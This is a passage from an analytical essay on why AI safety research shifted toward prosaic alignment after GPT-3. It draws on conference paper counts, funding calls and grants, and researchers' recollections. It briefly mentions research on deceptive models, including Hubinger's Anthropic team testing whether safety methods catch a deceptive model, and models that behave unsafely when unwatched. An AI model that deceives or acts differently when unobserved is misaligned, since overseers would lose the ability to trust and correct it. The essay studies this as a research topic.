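| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

If GPT-3 and the essays about it had caused a rush into safety research, some of that work should have appeared at these conferences by 2022, even allowing a year or more to do and publish it. But the share of safety papers had barely changed by then. The big rise came in 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled.

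Until 2022, the largest group of safety papers was on adversarial robustness (stopping small, deliberate changes to an input from fooling a model). Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and is the largest topic over the whole period, with 657 papers. Methods for training models to behave well come second with 457 papers, while agent foundations has 27.

The line between safety and ordinary machine learning is blurry, and the project relied on a language model to draw it. The conferences are also a poor place to look for theorists who mostly publish on forums. Even so, the figures indicate that people outside the established safety field wrote most of the new prosaic work. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked did.

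### What happened to agent foundations?

Agent foundations, narrowly defined, makes up just over 1% of each count: 10 of the roughly 770 outputs in the 2025 review, 8 of the 614 staff, and 27 of the 2,328 conference papers. A fairer comparison with 2019 and 2020 would include other theory. Together, agent foundations and other theory fell from 24% of the main groups' technical pieces in Larks's reviews for those two years to 8% of the outputs in the 2025 review.

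The absolute amount of published theory did not fall. *Theory*, a page on the 2025 review's website, lists 65 papers for the year:

- **Agent foundations (10):** definitions of basic ideas such as agency and optimisation.
- **Behaviour alignment theory (10):** proofs about what powerful agents would tend to do, such as seek power.
- **Natural abstractions (10):** whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, so that people could find theirs inside an AI.
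- **Other corrigibility (9):** how to build an AI that accepts correction.
- **High-actuation spaces (7):** how to describe an AI's goals without assuming anything about the hardware it runs on.
- **The learning-theoretic agenda (6):** Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a single mathematical theory that covers both people and the AIs they would want.
- **Heuristic explanations (5):** ways to predict from a network's structure when it will do something extreme.
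- **Tiling agents (4):** how an agent could rewrite itself and keep its goals.
- **Asymptotic guarantees (4):** proofs that a safety method would work with enough data, training and computing power.

The 2025 reviewers searched far more widely than Larks had, and MIRI kept most of its results private in 2020, so the increase from a handful of pieces to 65 overstates the real growth. But output shows no sign of having collapsed. By comparison, interpretability researchers produced 77 papers on just two of their agendas, tracing the circuits in a network and breaking its activity into recognisable features.

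The number of theorists is less certain. The review's guesses for eight of these nine agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people, and it gave no guess for the ninth, agent foundations. Since some people belong to several agendas, the true number may be well below the upper end. MIRI alone had expected to have 20 research staff in 2020, though not all of them working on agent foundations.

MIRI, the organisation most associated with agent foundations, stopped funding a team to work on it but did not turn to prosaic alignment. By early 2024 its leaders had little hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and they made policy and public communication their priorities. The agent foundations team left that summer. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says "MIRI is a policy org now." In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which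 calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

Several former MIRI researchers continued their work elsewhere. Abram Demski still works on tiling agents, and Sam Eisenstat on natural abstractions. The 2025 review ends with a passage by Demski. He recalls a decade in which research partners on AI safety slowly drifted apart, until a conversation with Scott Garrabrant that spring felt "more concrete, more actionable". Demski and Garrabrant had both been at MIRI for years.

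The other groups were tiny. In the 2025 headcount, Dovetail Research had five people, Kosoy's group CORAL had two, and Orthogonal had one. Orthogonal grew out of Tamsin Leake's plan to state a goal entirely in mathematics and have an AI work out what that goal implies. The 2024 review listed that plan among its theory agendas, but the 2025 edition didn't.

Some theoretical work had also become prosaic. ARC's work on heuristic explanations is about trained networks rather than ideal agents. Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, uses a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to find when in training a network acquires new structure. Another small group, Simplex, studies what a system has to keep track of to predict the future, and looks for corresponding patterns inside language models. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI),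 covers how training shapes what a model does in unfamiliar situations. A model can do well on its training data and still behave unsafely when its inputs change or people stop watching it closely.

These subjects gave mathematicians a way into prosaic alignment that had barely existed in 2020. Because of them, counting only experiments as prosaic and all mathematics as agent foundations makes the shift look larger than it was.

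### Switchers and newcomers

Nobody has counted how many people already in the safety field moved to prosaic alignment, but the 2025 headcount gives a rough upper limit. The organisations in it that existed by 2020, including MIRI and FHI, account for 154 people, based on their latest staff numbers. If a third of those people worked on agent foundations or similar theory in 2020, the highest share consistent with the earlier figures, and all of that third later switched, they would make up only 8% of the technical staff in 2025.

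The actual share must be lower, because some theorists stayed with theory, some went into policy and some left. Organisations founded in 2021 or later employed about 480 of the 614 people, or 78%. Some of their staff were already in the field, as at Redwood and ARC, but the field had far too few people in 2020 to fill all those jobs.

A handful of researchers switched to prosaic alignment. Besides Shlegeris, Alex Turner is a clear case. He had proved theorems about when the best strategy for an agent involves gaining power. By 2024 he was steering language models by changing their internal activity, and by 2025 he was at Google DeepMind. Thomas Kwa once studied idealised agents that plan towards a goal. He now works at METR, which measures how long a task an AI can complete by itself. Kwa came to safety research after 2020, so he was not part of the field that the essays on scaling first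 addressed.

Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic, where he led a team that tests whether the company's safety methods would catch a deceptive model. This was not much of a shift toward prosaic alignment, because his public work at MIRI was already prosaic.

Many newcomers came through MATS, a programme that began in 2021 and pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the conference data, MATS led 48 safety papers, slightly more than any other safety organisation or company the project tracked. New researchers who joined language model projects through such programmes increased the number of people working on prosaic alignment without reducing the number working on theory.

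Some of these newcomers might have worked on agent foundations if they had arrived in 2015, when it was a much larger part of the field. Their absence doesn't appear in any headcount, but it may have affected agent foundations more than the departure of the few researchers who left.

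## Did funders move their money?

Funders spent much more on prosaic alignment after 2020, but they seem to have used mostly new money rather than cutting support for theory. The biggest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), put out an open call for prosaic research in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. In 2026 the largest grant yet for technical safety research went to an organisation that emphasises theory.

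### Before GPT-3

Open Philanthropy had funded MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI before 2020, so it was already paying for both theory and prosaic research when GPT-3 came out.

At least one smaller donor had also chosen prosaic work long before language models looked promising. Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, offered about $120,000 to independent researchers, at $10,000 a month for up to a year. The call, dated August 2017, gives October 2017 as the date of his first grants but also says he made them "last October", so they must be from 2016. He gave $40,000 to three people in that round and had allocated $70,000 in total by August 2017.

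Christiano was the leading advocate of prosaic alignment, but he was willing to fund theory too. Some of the 20 topics he suggested were clearly prosaic, such as how to train an AI to give an overseer the information needed to check its work. Others were close to MIRI's interests, such as formally defining a process that learns from evidence without the known faults of idealised learners. None mentioned language models, since GPT-2 was still 18 months away.

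### Cotra's proposal

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* described research that she thought Open Philanthropy might support, though it gave only her personal view. Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3's training data included so much about illness that the model could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text, so it tended to answer as a random internet user would. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how to get the best advice the model could give when it had more medical knowledge than the people training it. She saw this as a small version of the long-term problem of supervising AI that is more capable than any person.

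The projects she suggested used a method she called "sandwiching", in which a model is better at some task than one group of people but worse than another. For example, researchers might first fine-tune a model to write short programs, using feedback from expert software engineers. They would then try to get equally good programs using only people who can't code. Those people could have help, such as other models that explain technical terms or a procedure that breaks each problem into parts they can judge. The researchers could check whether this had worked by comparing the results with programs from the expert-trained model.

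A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* thought people had been failing at sandwiching for centuries. The commenter gave the example of a business owner who doesn't know the law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter expected that an owner who also knew the law would get a much better contract. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might need new ideas, but thought attempting it could produce them.

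Several of Cotra's reasons would appeal to a funder whatever it thought about scaling. Funders and reviewers can judge an experiment on a large model more easily than pen-and-paper theory. The work also depends less on a rare talent for theory. Cotra thought a strong software engineer could retrain for it in 6 to 12 months, and that it could eventually absorb a constant share of all machine learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%. The bottleneck was that only a few organisations offered such jobs.

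Cotra also suspected that most people achieve more in a small field as it grows, because the first to arrive have no mentors, nobody to hire and no audience. The earlier worked example assumed instead that the first few people to switch are worth the most. If she was right, funding a whole group of researchers could do more good than persuading a few individuals with an essay.

Cotra also considered whether these projects would speed up AI. She estimated that total spending on AI was about 100 times spending on this kind of alignment research. Each dollar for alignment would therefore have to attract about $100 of extra AI investment for both to grow by the same proportion, which she thought unlikely. A commenter objected that safety researchers' work might be closer to general AI than most commercial research, so counting dollars could understate the harm.

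She did think an exciting demonstration was much more likely to attract investors than a written argument, and she saw a stronger case for caution about her own proposal than about public discussion of timelines. If she was right, the research that open discussion was meant to encourage may have carried a greater risk of speeding up AI than the discussion did.

### MIRI's reply

Yudkowsky and Hubinger commented on a draft, and their exchange with Cotra was published the same month. Yudkowsky was much more positive than she had expected. He wrote that GPT-3 obviously contained a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He thought everyone would die if people understood superhuman AI that poorly, so he put more hope in looking inside the model than in better ways of training it from outside.

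MIRI's co-founder also advised funders to describe the problem clearly and leave applicants to propose solutions, because about 19 in 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. He was pessimistic about most prosaic research but still wanted the best of it to get money. He said that if Open Philanthropy turned down a proposal as good as the 2020 paper on summarisation, he would write to other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it.

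Hubinger worried that researchers who tried to make a model useful for a specific task would spend most of their time on product engineering. He preferred to ask them to make GPT-3 answer questions honestly. Cotra replied that people might then concentrate on mistakes anyone can spot, when the interesting cases are where the model knows more than its trainers. Hubinger said he hadn't considered this, and it partly persuaded him.

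### The 2021 call for proposals

Cotra had written in March that Open Philanthropy wasn't seeking applications for this kind of work. But on 28 October, Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy posted a call for such applications on LessWrong, titled *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. The call offered up to $1 million per project over two years, and was based on the assumption that developers would build advanced AI from large neural networks.

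Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* described several ways training a neural network on human feedback might fail. People may be unable to judge very complex behaviour. A network may also learn the wrong goal but behave well throughout training, so its developers release it. Open Philanthropy sought proposals in four areas: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI.

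In the part on human feedback, Cotra and her colleagues particularly wanted projects that fine-tuned GPT-3 or a similar model. They also wanted non-experts to evaluate work in fields such as law, medicine and programming, an approach very close to sandwiching. Interpretability and honest AI were nearer to what Yudkowsky and Hubinger had asked for, though that doesn't show their comments influenced the call.

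Open Philanthropy also offered to pay OpenAI's fees for fine-tuning its larger models. It told applicants about free models too, including GPT-J, which EleutherAI had released that June.

The grants followed in April 2022. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, lists $16.6 million in grants to 24 recipients. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one on something else. All but one were at universities or similar academic institutes. Open Philanthropy was therefore mainly paying academics to do safety research, rather than paying theorists at MIRI to change subject.

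By Cotra's estimate, other alignment research was already receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, so this was a sizeable addition but didn't dominate the funding. She had also said that conceptual research, experiments in simple games, and mainstream research on robustness and interpretability had received far more money and time than her kind of work. Much of that work was already prosaic, so her comparison doesn't imply that most of the money had gone to agent foundations.

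### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was larger. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The request listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where proposals would face a high bar.

| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
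|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing ways to make models misbehave | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Understanding what happens inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from general principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If prosaic research means all research on systems trained with roughly present methods, including theory, then 19 of the 21 areas were prosaic, as was the whole 2021 call. None of the 21 was specifically about agent foundations. In 2025 a theorist could still have applied under "other approaches", which covered conceptual research and entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligence, but Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants who had a choice to avoid both.

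The funder said the areas on its list were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", not that they were the most important ones. A funder whose evaluators know machine learning will find machine learning proposals easier to assess, which gives it a reason to favour prosaic work whatever its staff think of the scaling hypothesis.

The call did include some theory. Open Philanthropy doubted that existing safety methods would keep working on AI far more capable than people, and it wanted "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. One of the call's 21 areas was theoretical work on why trained models generalise well in some cases and badly in others.

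### Did the prosaic share rise at other funders?

The published totals can't answer this. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026, estimates how much each funder gives but doesn't divide the money by type of research. These are *AI safety funder bulletin*'s figures for some of the main ones:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
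| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money may appear twice because funders give to one another. The numbers also include a lot besides alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Still, Coefficient Giving accounted for about three quarters of the 2025 total, so the overall share depends mostly on its choices.

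Calculating the prosaic and agent foundations shares for 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025 would require classifying each funder's grants one by one. Even the totals for past years can change. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, a 2022 version of the page on the April grants, listed a total of $14.5 million, about $2 million less than the later figure. Four of its 24 recipients are missing from the later list, which has four new names.

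The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 grants in 2025, distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the fund among the backers of a research group that runs experiments on current AI systems. But many of Tallinn's stated priorities are restrictions on AI, such as liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. If the fund now gives a smaller share of its money to theory, more of the difference may have gone to policy than to prosaic research.

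The Long-Term Future Fund gives small grants, typically $5,000 to $200,000, often to people working alone. In the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader who could see that most of the money went to AI risk asked for a breakdown by cause and was told that the fund didn't have a good one. A breakdown by type of alignment research would be even harder to produce.

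The FTX Future Fund operated too briefly to show a trend. It began making grants in 2022 and ended that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

### New money for theory

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the main example of government funding, and it pays for theory. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation and one of the partners, advertised grants of up to £1 million per project, along with up to £5 million of computing credits from Amazon.

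The project received more than 800 applications and chose 60 of them in the first half of 2026, by which time it had raised £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one of the funded projects, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying what rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control, and when it should be made to forget things.

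In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a different way to adjust a network's parameters during training. Researchers usually can't predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their method is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which might let people steer training away from unsafe solutions. The project resembles MIRI's abandoned search for an optimiser that people could understand, but Silverstein and Ganguli are working on ordinary neural networks. Ganguli is also on the later list of recipients from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

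OpenAI gave the project £5.6 million ($7.5 million). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that large AI companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI wanted to support independent work that people can do elsewhere, including "conceptual approaches". This gives outside funders a reason to favour theory even if they expect general AI to be prosaic. The more experimental work the companies do themselves, the less an outside funder adds by paying for more of it.

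Coefficient Giving made a much bigger commitment to theory in July 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant to Resolution, a new non-profit founded by researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and Timaeus. The base grant is $108 million, and Resolution would receive another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. The full amount is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call and about 27 times what MIRI spent in 2019.

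Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments. Its interests include learning theory, ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't check themselves, and game theory, under which it lists agent foundations. It hopes to apply some ideas from agent foundations to existing language models. Most of its other interests concern trained networks, which makes much of the theory prosaic, but it hasn't said how much of the grant will go to agent foundations.

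Resolution's founders argue that progress in AI has made theory a better investment. Language models can now do useful mathematics, so a lot of theoretical research could be automated. Automated researchers will make mistakes, but proofs give people another way to catch them. In 2020 orthonormal and others took the success of language models as a reason to support more prosaic projects. Six years later, that success helped theorists raise more money than MIRI had ever spent in a year.

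### What reasons did funders give?

None of the main explanations for these calls and grants cites the scaling essays of 2020. The 2021 call instead refers readers to Cotra's report on timelines, posts by Christiano, and a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. It also suggests a report on AI safety by Richard Ngo and books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy recommended these to explain its views to applicants, so the list doesn't show what had persuaded its own staff. In her March post, Cotra said the research she wanted had hardly been possible until about 2019, because researchers had no suitable models, and that the field had formed most of its plans before then. She credited conversations with Christiano and Karnofsky for much of her thinking. Funders don't list everything that influenced them, so the 2020 essays may still have played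 a part.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was citing steady progress in AI and the many researchers who expected human-level AI within a decade. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) was the most explicit about timelines. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now thought transformative AI might arrive sooner, mainly because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, coding agents, AI companies' revenue, and personal experience of using AI every day.

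According to the same statement, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The increase was partly due to shorter timelines, but Coefficient Giving also expected many new donors to arrive and wanted organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well.

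Shorter timelines explain the size and speed of the increase better than they explain which research benefited. Besides the grant to Resolution, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose work is prosaic, and another $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made that grant 12 days after first discussing it.

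Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its work. If so, it doesn't need to take money from theorists to pay for prosaic research, though its grantmakers still have to decide whose proposals to read first.

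## Was it the writing or the models that changed minds?

The models changed more minds than the essays of 2020 and 2021 did. But many of the people who contributed most to prosaic alignment had taken it up before GPT-3 existed, partly because of arguments Christiano had been publishing since 2016. The essays probably persuaded only a few people directly, and may have mattered more by influencing what readers concluded from results they would have seen anyway.

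An essay's effect depends on what would otherwise have persuaded its readers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 30 months after the GPT-3 paper. If ChatGPT would have persuaded someone anyway, an essay could have persuaded that person at most two and a half years earlier. If essays did this for ten researchers, they would have added 25 years of work, about as much as the 300 technical safety researchers of 2022 did in a month. Those years may have been worth more than average, because someone who arrived early could start a group and train others.

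### What each cause would predict

| Possible cause | Who should have moved | When |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and forum posts | LessWrong readers, including theorists | From summer 2020 |
| Using GPT-3 | Anyone with access, whatever they had read | From mid-2020, as access widened |
| Published scaling laws | People who follow machine learning papers | From early 2020 |
| Success of training on human feedback | Researchers and companies that wanted more useful models | From late 2020 to 2022 |
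| ChatGPT | People with little earlier interest in AI | From 2023 |
| Hiring by AI companies | Engineers and new graduates | Whenever companies had money, especially from 2021 |

The causes that began in 2020 are hard to separate by date because so much happened that year. Dates are more useful for judging ChatGPT's effect. Safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences rose sharply only in 2024, and researchers wrote most of that year's papers after ChatGPT's release. But companies also began to release capable models that anyone could download in 2023, which made safety research cheaper, so the rise can't all be attributed to ChatGPT.

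Only a handful of the theorists who read LessWrong switched to prosaic alignment. If the essays had been the main cause of the shift, many more should have switched, because these theorists saw the essays and started out furthest from that approach.

In 2019, before most of the scaling results came in, Jan Leike, then a researcher at DeepMind, told its safety team that general AI might be about six years away, for reasons close to the scaling hypothesis. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that almost nobody at the company was sympathetic except Shane Legg. Gwern Branwen writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that DeepMind was giving priority to scaling by May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Leike's talk made little difference at DeepMind until GPT-3 existed, though one talk is a weak test of what argument can do.

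### The people who built GPT-2 and GPT-3

Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and describes himself as a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When Fortune (2023) asked why he had left OpenAI, he said a group there held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues did. They believed that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that scaling alone wouldn't give a model good values, so somebody also had to work on alignment.

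Amodei became convinced of scaling by experimental results rather than by an essay. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said he formed his view between 2014 and 2017. While working on speech recognition at Baidu, he tried adding layers to a network and training it for longer, and saw very consistent improvements. He then found the same pattern in other fields. GPT-1 convinced him that it held for language, because a network that had only learned to predict text could do other tasks after a little more training.

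His interest in alignment gave him a further reason to build larger models. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, he said the whole reason for scaling the models up was that earlier ones "weren't smart enough" for training on human feedback. OpenAI's work on debate had the same difficulty, because a person can judge a debate between two AI systems only if the systems argue coherently, and those of 2018 didn't. Another founder added that the scaling research was done within the safety team. The team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously, so scaling laws were partly a public argument from the start, based on measurements.

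These recollections are convenient for Anthropic, which sells large models and says it needs them for safety research. But Amodei had said much the same in 2019, before Anthropic existed. He told the journalist Karen Hao, whom Ngo quotes, that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

Amodei probably had other motives for scaling up GPT-3 too. Ngo understands that he wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate, supported building stronger models for alignment research. Christiano, the leading advocate of prosaic alignment, apparently argued against it inside OpenAI, although those models later made prosaic alignment popular.

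Alignment research was one of OpenAI's reasons for building GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that later drew so many people into the field. Some work on prosaic alignment therefore came before GPT-3 and contributed to it. OpenAI might well have built both models without its safety researchers, because GPT-1, which was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, was promising enough for someone to enlarge.

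Ngo considers Christiano's public writing the main source of the arguments that changed how the alignment community saw the problem. He also thinks the prosaic approach became an excuse for almost any work that AI companies wanted to do, so he has little reason to flatter Christiano by exaggerating his influence. Ngo warns, however, that other people had influence that left fewer traces. Amodei, for example, wrote a long document about scaling around 2018 and never published it.

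Results still mattered to people who already believed in scaling. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, the founders thought in 2019 that logical reasoning, long-term memory and several other abilities might be barriers to progress, and they grew more confident as models got past some of these barriers.

### Why Cotra's timelines shortened

Ajeya Cotra left an unusually detailed record of changing her mind. In August 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*) and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

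Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* lists her reasons for the update roughly in order of importance. The first is a lower bar for transformative AI. She had assumed that AI would need to do almost everything a scientist can do from a computer, but she now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough. For example, if the field needs ten more years of work to build an AI scientist, AI that makes the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

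She had also expected such a system to need a person's ability to learn new skills quickly, which would be expensive to train, but an AI that mostly wrote machine learning code could do without it. She credited discussions with the researcher Carl Shulman, Christiano, Kokotajlo and others for her thinking on these points.

New results came lower on Cotra's list. Deep learning had kept improving, but she had already thought it 80% likely that scaled-up versions of 2020 methods would eventually be enough, so this raised her confidence only modestly. Models had beaten forecasters' predictions on some tests, but she wasn't sure how much weight to give that. The last item was a correction, because she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the rates of progress her report assumed for hardware and algorithms, that mistake alone makes a difference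 of about four years, or less if spending also grows.

In her list, Cotra therefore gives most of the credit to further thought and private conversation. Public writing may have reached her indirectly, since Kokotajlo was also arguing for short timelines on LessWrong. The models may also have influenced her indirectly, because it is easier to imagine AI automating research after seeing programs that write code. Her comparison also misses some of GPT-3's first impact, because her starting numbers already included it.

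She was suspicious of her own reasons. Most people in her social circle felt that AI was close. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought almost everyone outside that circle would have called them too short. She also felt pressure the other way, since a large revision would make her earlier forecast look worse.

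The new forecast had little effect on funding. In theory it was a reason to favour AI risk over causes such as preventing pandemics, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI risk and lacked the capacity to find and assess enough grants. Cotra expected mainly to become more forceful when recruiting people. She was more cautious partly because, less than four months before ChatGPT came out, few language model products seemed to offer more than novelty.

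### What other people remember

Some people say the model itself changed their minds. In July 2020 a contributor to *With the rise of GPT-3, does anyone else feel that the situation* described everyone as "dazzled and shocked" by what GPT-3 could do with the right prompt. The contributor found its imitations of particular people especially disturbing. Their last comparable shock had been AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. That had led them to study neural networks.

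A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* knew of Cotra's 2020 report but thought it "ludicrously optimistic" about how soon general AI would come. Later progress in AI, not the report, persuaded this commenter that the safety community had been right about where AI was heading.

Andy Jones's case is the best evidence for Gwern's influence. He linked to Gwern's newsletter in a diary entry about a week before OpenAI began offering outsiders access to GPT-3, so he can't have been reacting to using the model. He may, however, have been reacting to the results Gwern described rather than to Gwern's interpretation of them.

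In *Retrospective*, Søren Elverlin (2023) credits a different text, Cotra's proposal for aligning narrowly superhuman models. He began to consider shorter timelines in early 2021 and prepared to leave a comfortable job as a software developer. His reading group studied the proposal, and he found its argument compelling. He then founded a safety startup, which failed partly because language models advanced so fast. Two years later, *My thoughts on AI and personal future plan after learning about AI*, by the blogger ziyuewang25, described looking for a direction after four months of learning about AI safety and using Christiano's map of alignment topics to compare the options. Both writers were already worried and used what they read to decide what to do. The texts that helped them described problems to work on, which the essays about scaling mostly didn't.

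Academics seem to have taken up safety research when it became useful. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that safety research based on current methods grew slowly for years and then surged from 2020. GPT-3 had abilities that only a skilled user could bring out, so getting a model to do what it was capable of became an obvious problem with commercial value. For a while, professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. In 2021, and more so in 2022, established researchers began to approach Krueger with serious worries about human extinction.

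That was before ChatGPT, so GPT-3 and its successors evidently changed some minds without it. But the surge Krueger described barely shows in the conference papers of those years. Interest may have grown well before publications did, and Krueger, a professor known for worrying about extinction, will hear from colleagues who share the worry. Branwen had a different impression. In May 2022 he called scaling "still a minority paradigm" and thought the great majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it.

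These accounts probably make writing look more important than it was. Someone who read Gwern's essay and carried on as before had no reason to post about it. The accounts also come largely from forums, where people read more essays than most researchers do. Even so, nobody in these accounts says that Gwern's essay led them to give up other safety research.

Researchers may also misremember what they used to believe. According to Gwern, half a year after the GPT-3 paper's cool reception, researchers were explaining that they had predicted GPT-3's success all along. Anyone who remembers it that way doesn't remember changing their mind, so they can't say what changed it.

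### Human feedback, ChatGPT and jobs

Training on human feedback gave companies a reason to pay for alignment research even if they didn't care about catastrophe. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

ChatGPT came partly out of the same work. At OpenAI, John Schulman led WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research, on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers joined for that reason. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations,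 but Ngo doubts this. If Christiano is right, human feedback deserves less credit for ChatGPT's effect.

ChatGPT reached people that the essays, the scaling laws and GPT-3 had not reached. In May 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT had created a "Sputnik moment" that panicked those companies into competing. He added that ordinary people don't know in advance what it will take to convince them.

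*Just Pivot to AI*, a post written after ChatGPT's release, says the scaling hypothesis had remained a secret, despite being public, until ChatGPT convinced Meta's researchers. Its author had previously told people not to work on AI at all, in case an impressive project spread the idea. Because ChatGPT had already spread it, the author now favoured working on some AI projects.

Prometheus called 2023 the year AI safety went mainstream and complained that moving into alignment research a year earlier would have made everything far easier (*Prometheus's Shortform*).

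Jobs could also move people toward prosaic alignment without changing their beliefs. One of Anthropic's founders recalled that in 2016 he wanted to help with AI safety but wasn't good at mathematics. Some people told him he would need to be excellent at decision theory, which is close to agent foundations. OpenAI told him he could help as an engineer, so he joined. He already believed safety mattered, and the job determined which kind of safety work he did. After 2020 the companies had many more such jobs, mainly because their models had succeeded.

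### Learning how to read a result

Gwern and Amodei both came across the argument for scaling long before they accepted it. Like Gwern, Amodei read Kurzweil in the mid-2000s, along with some of Yudkowsky's early work, and he thought the AI of the time was nowhere close. The commenter who dismissed Cotra's report went through something similar much later. All three read a prediction first and came to believe it once they saw results.

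They might have reached the same view from the results alone, but many people who saw the same results did not. Branwen thinks the critics of GPT-3 had missed earlier evidence, such as a 2017 Baidu paper on scaling laws, and overrated clever algorithms. An essay can help correct both mistakes. Repeated results did not make the evidence easy to interpret either. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that whenever developers scaled up their models, many people expected the next increase not to help.

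For many machine learning researchers, the head start from Gwern's essay can't have been long. By the end of 2020, GPT-3's writing had been impressing people for months, and most of those people had probably never read Gwern. The essay gave researchers an explanation perhaps half a year before they would have looked for one. It could have given a longer head start to people who knew only the free chatbots and translation tools of the time, which were far behind the best models, but few of those people were reading essays about scaling.

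The essay may have had more influence on people who already took AI seriously. Dwarkesh Patel introduced Branwen in 2024 as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI". If Patel is right, the essay helped people at AI companies, as well as safety researchers, interpret the results.

### How much did each cause contribute?

The judgement about ChatGPT is the most secure, because the dates fit and the numbers are large, while the one about the essays is the least. The best evidence on the essays would be applications for grants and training programmes from 2020 to 2022, because applicants explained their plans at the time, without hindsight.

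| Cause | Likely contribution to prosaic alignment's growth | What would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's writing from 2016 | Large among early safety researchers | Signs that they had chosen prosaic work before reading him |
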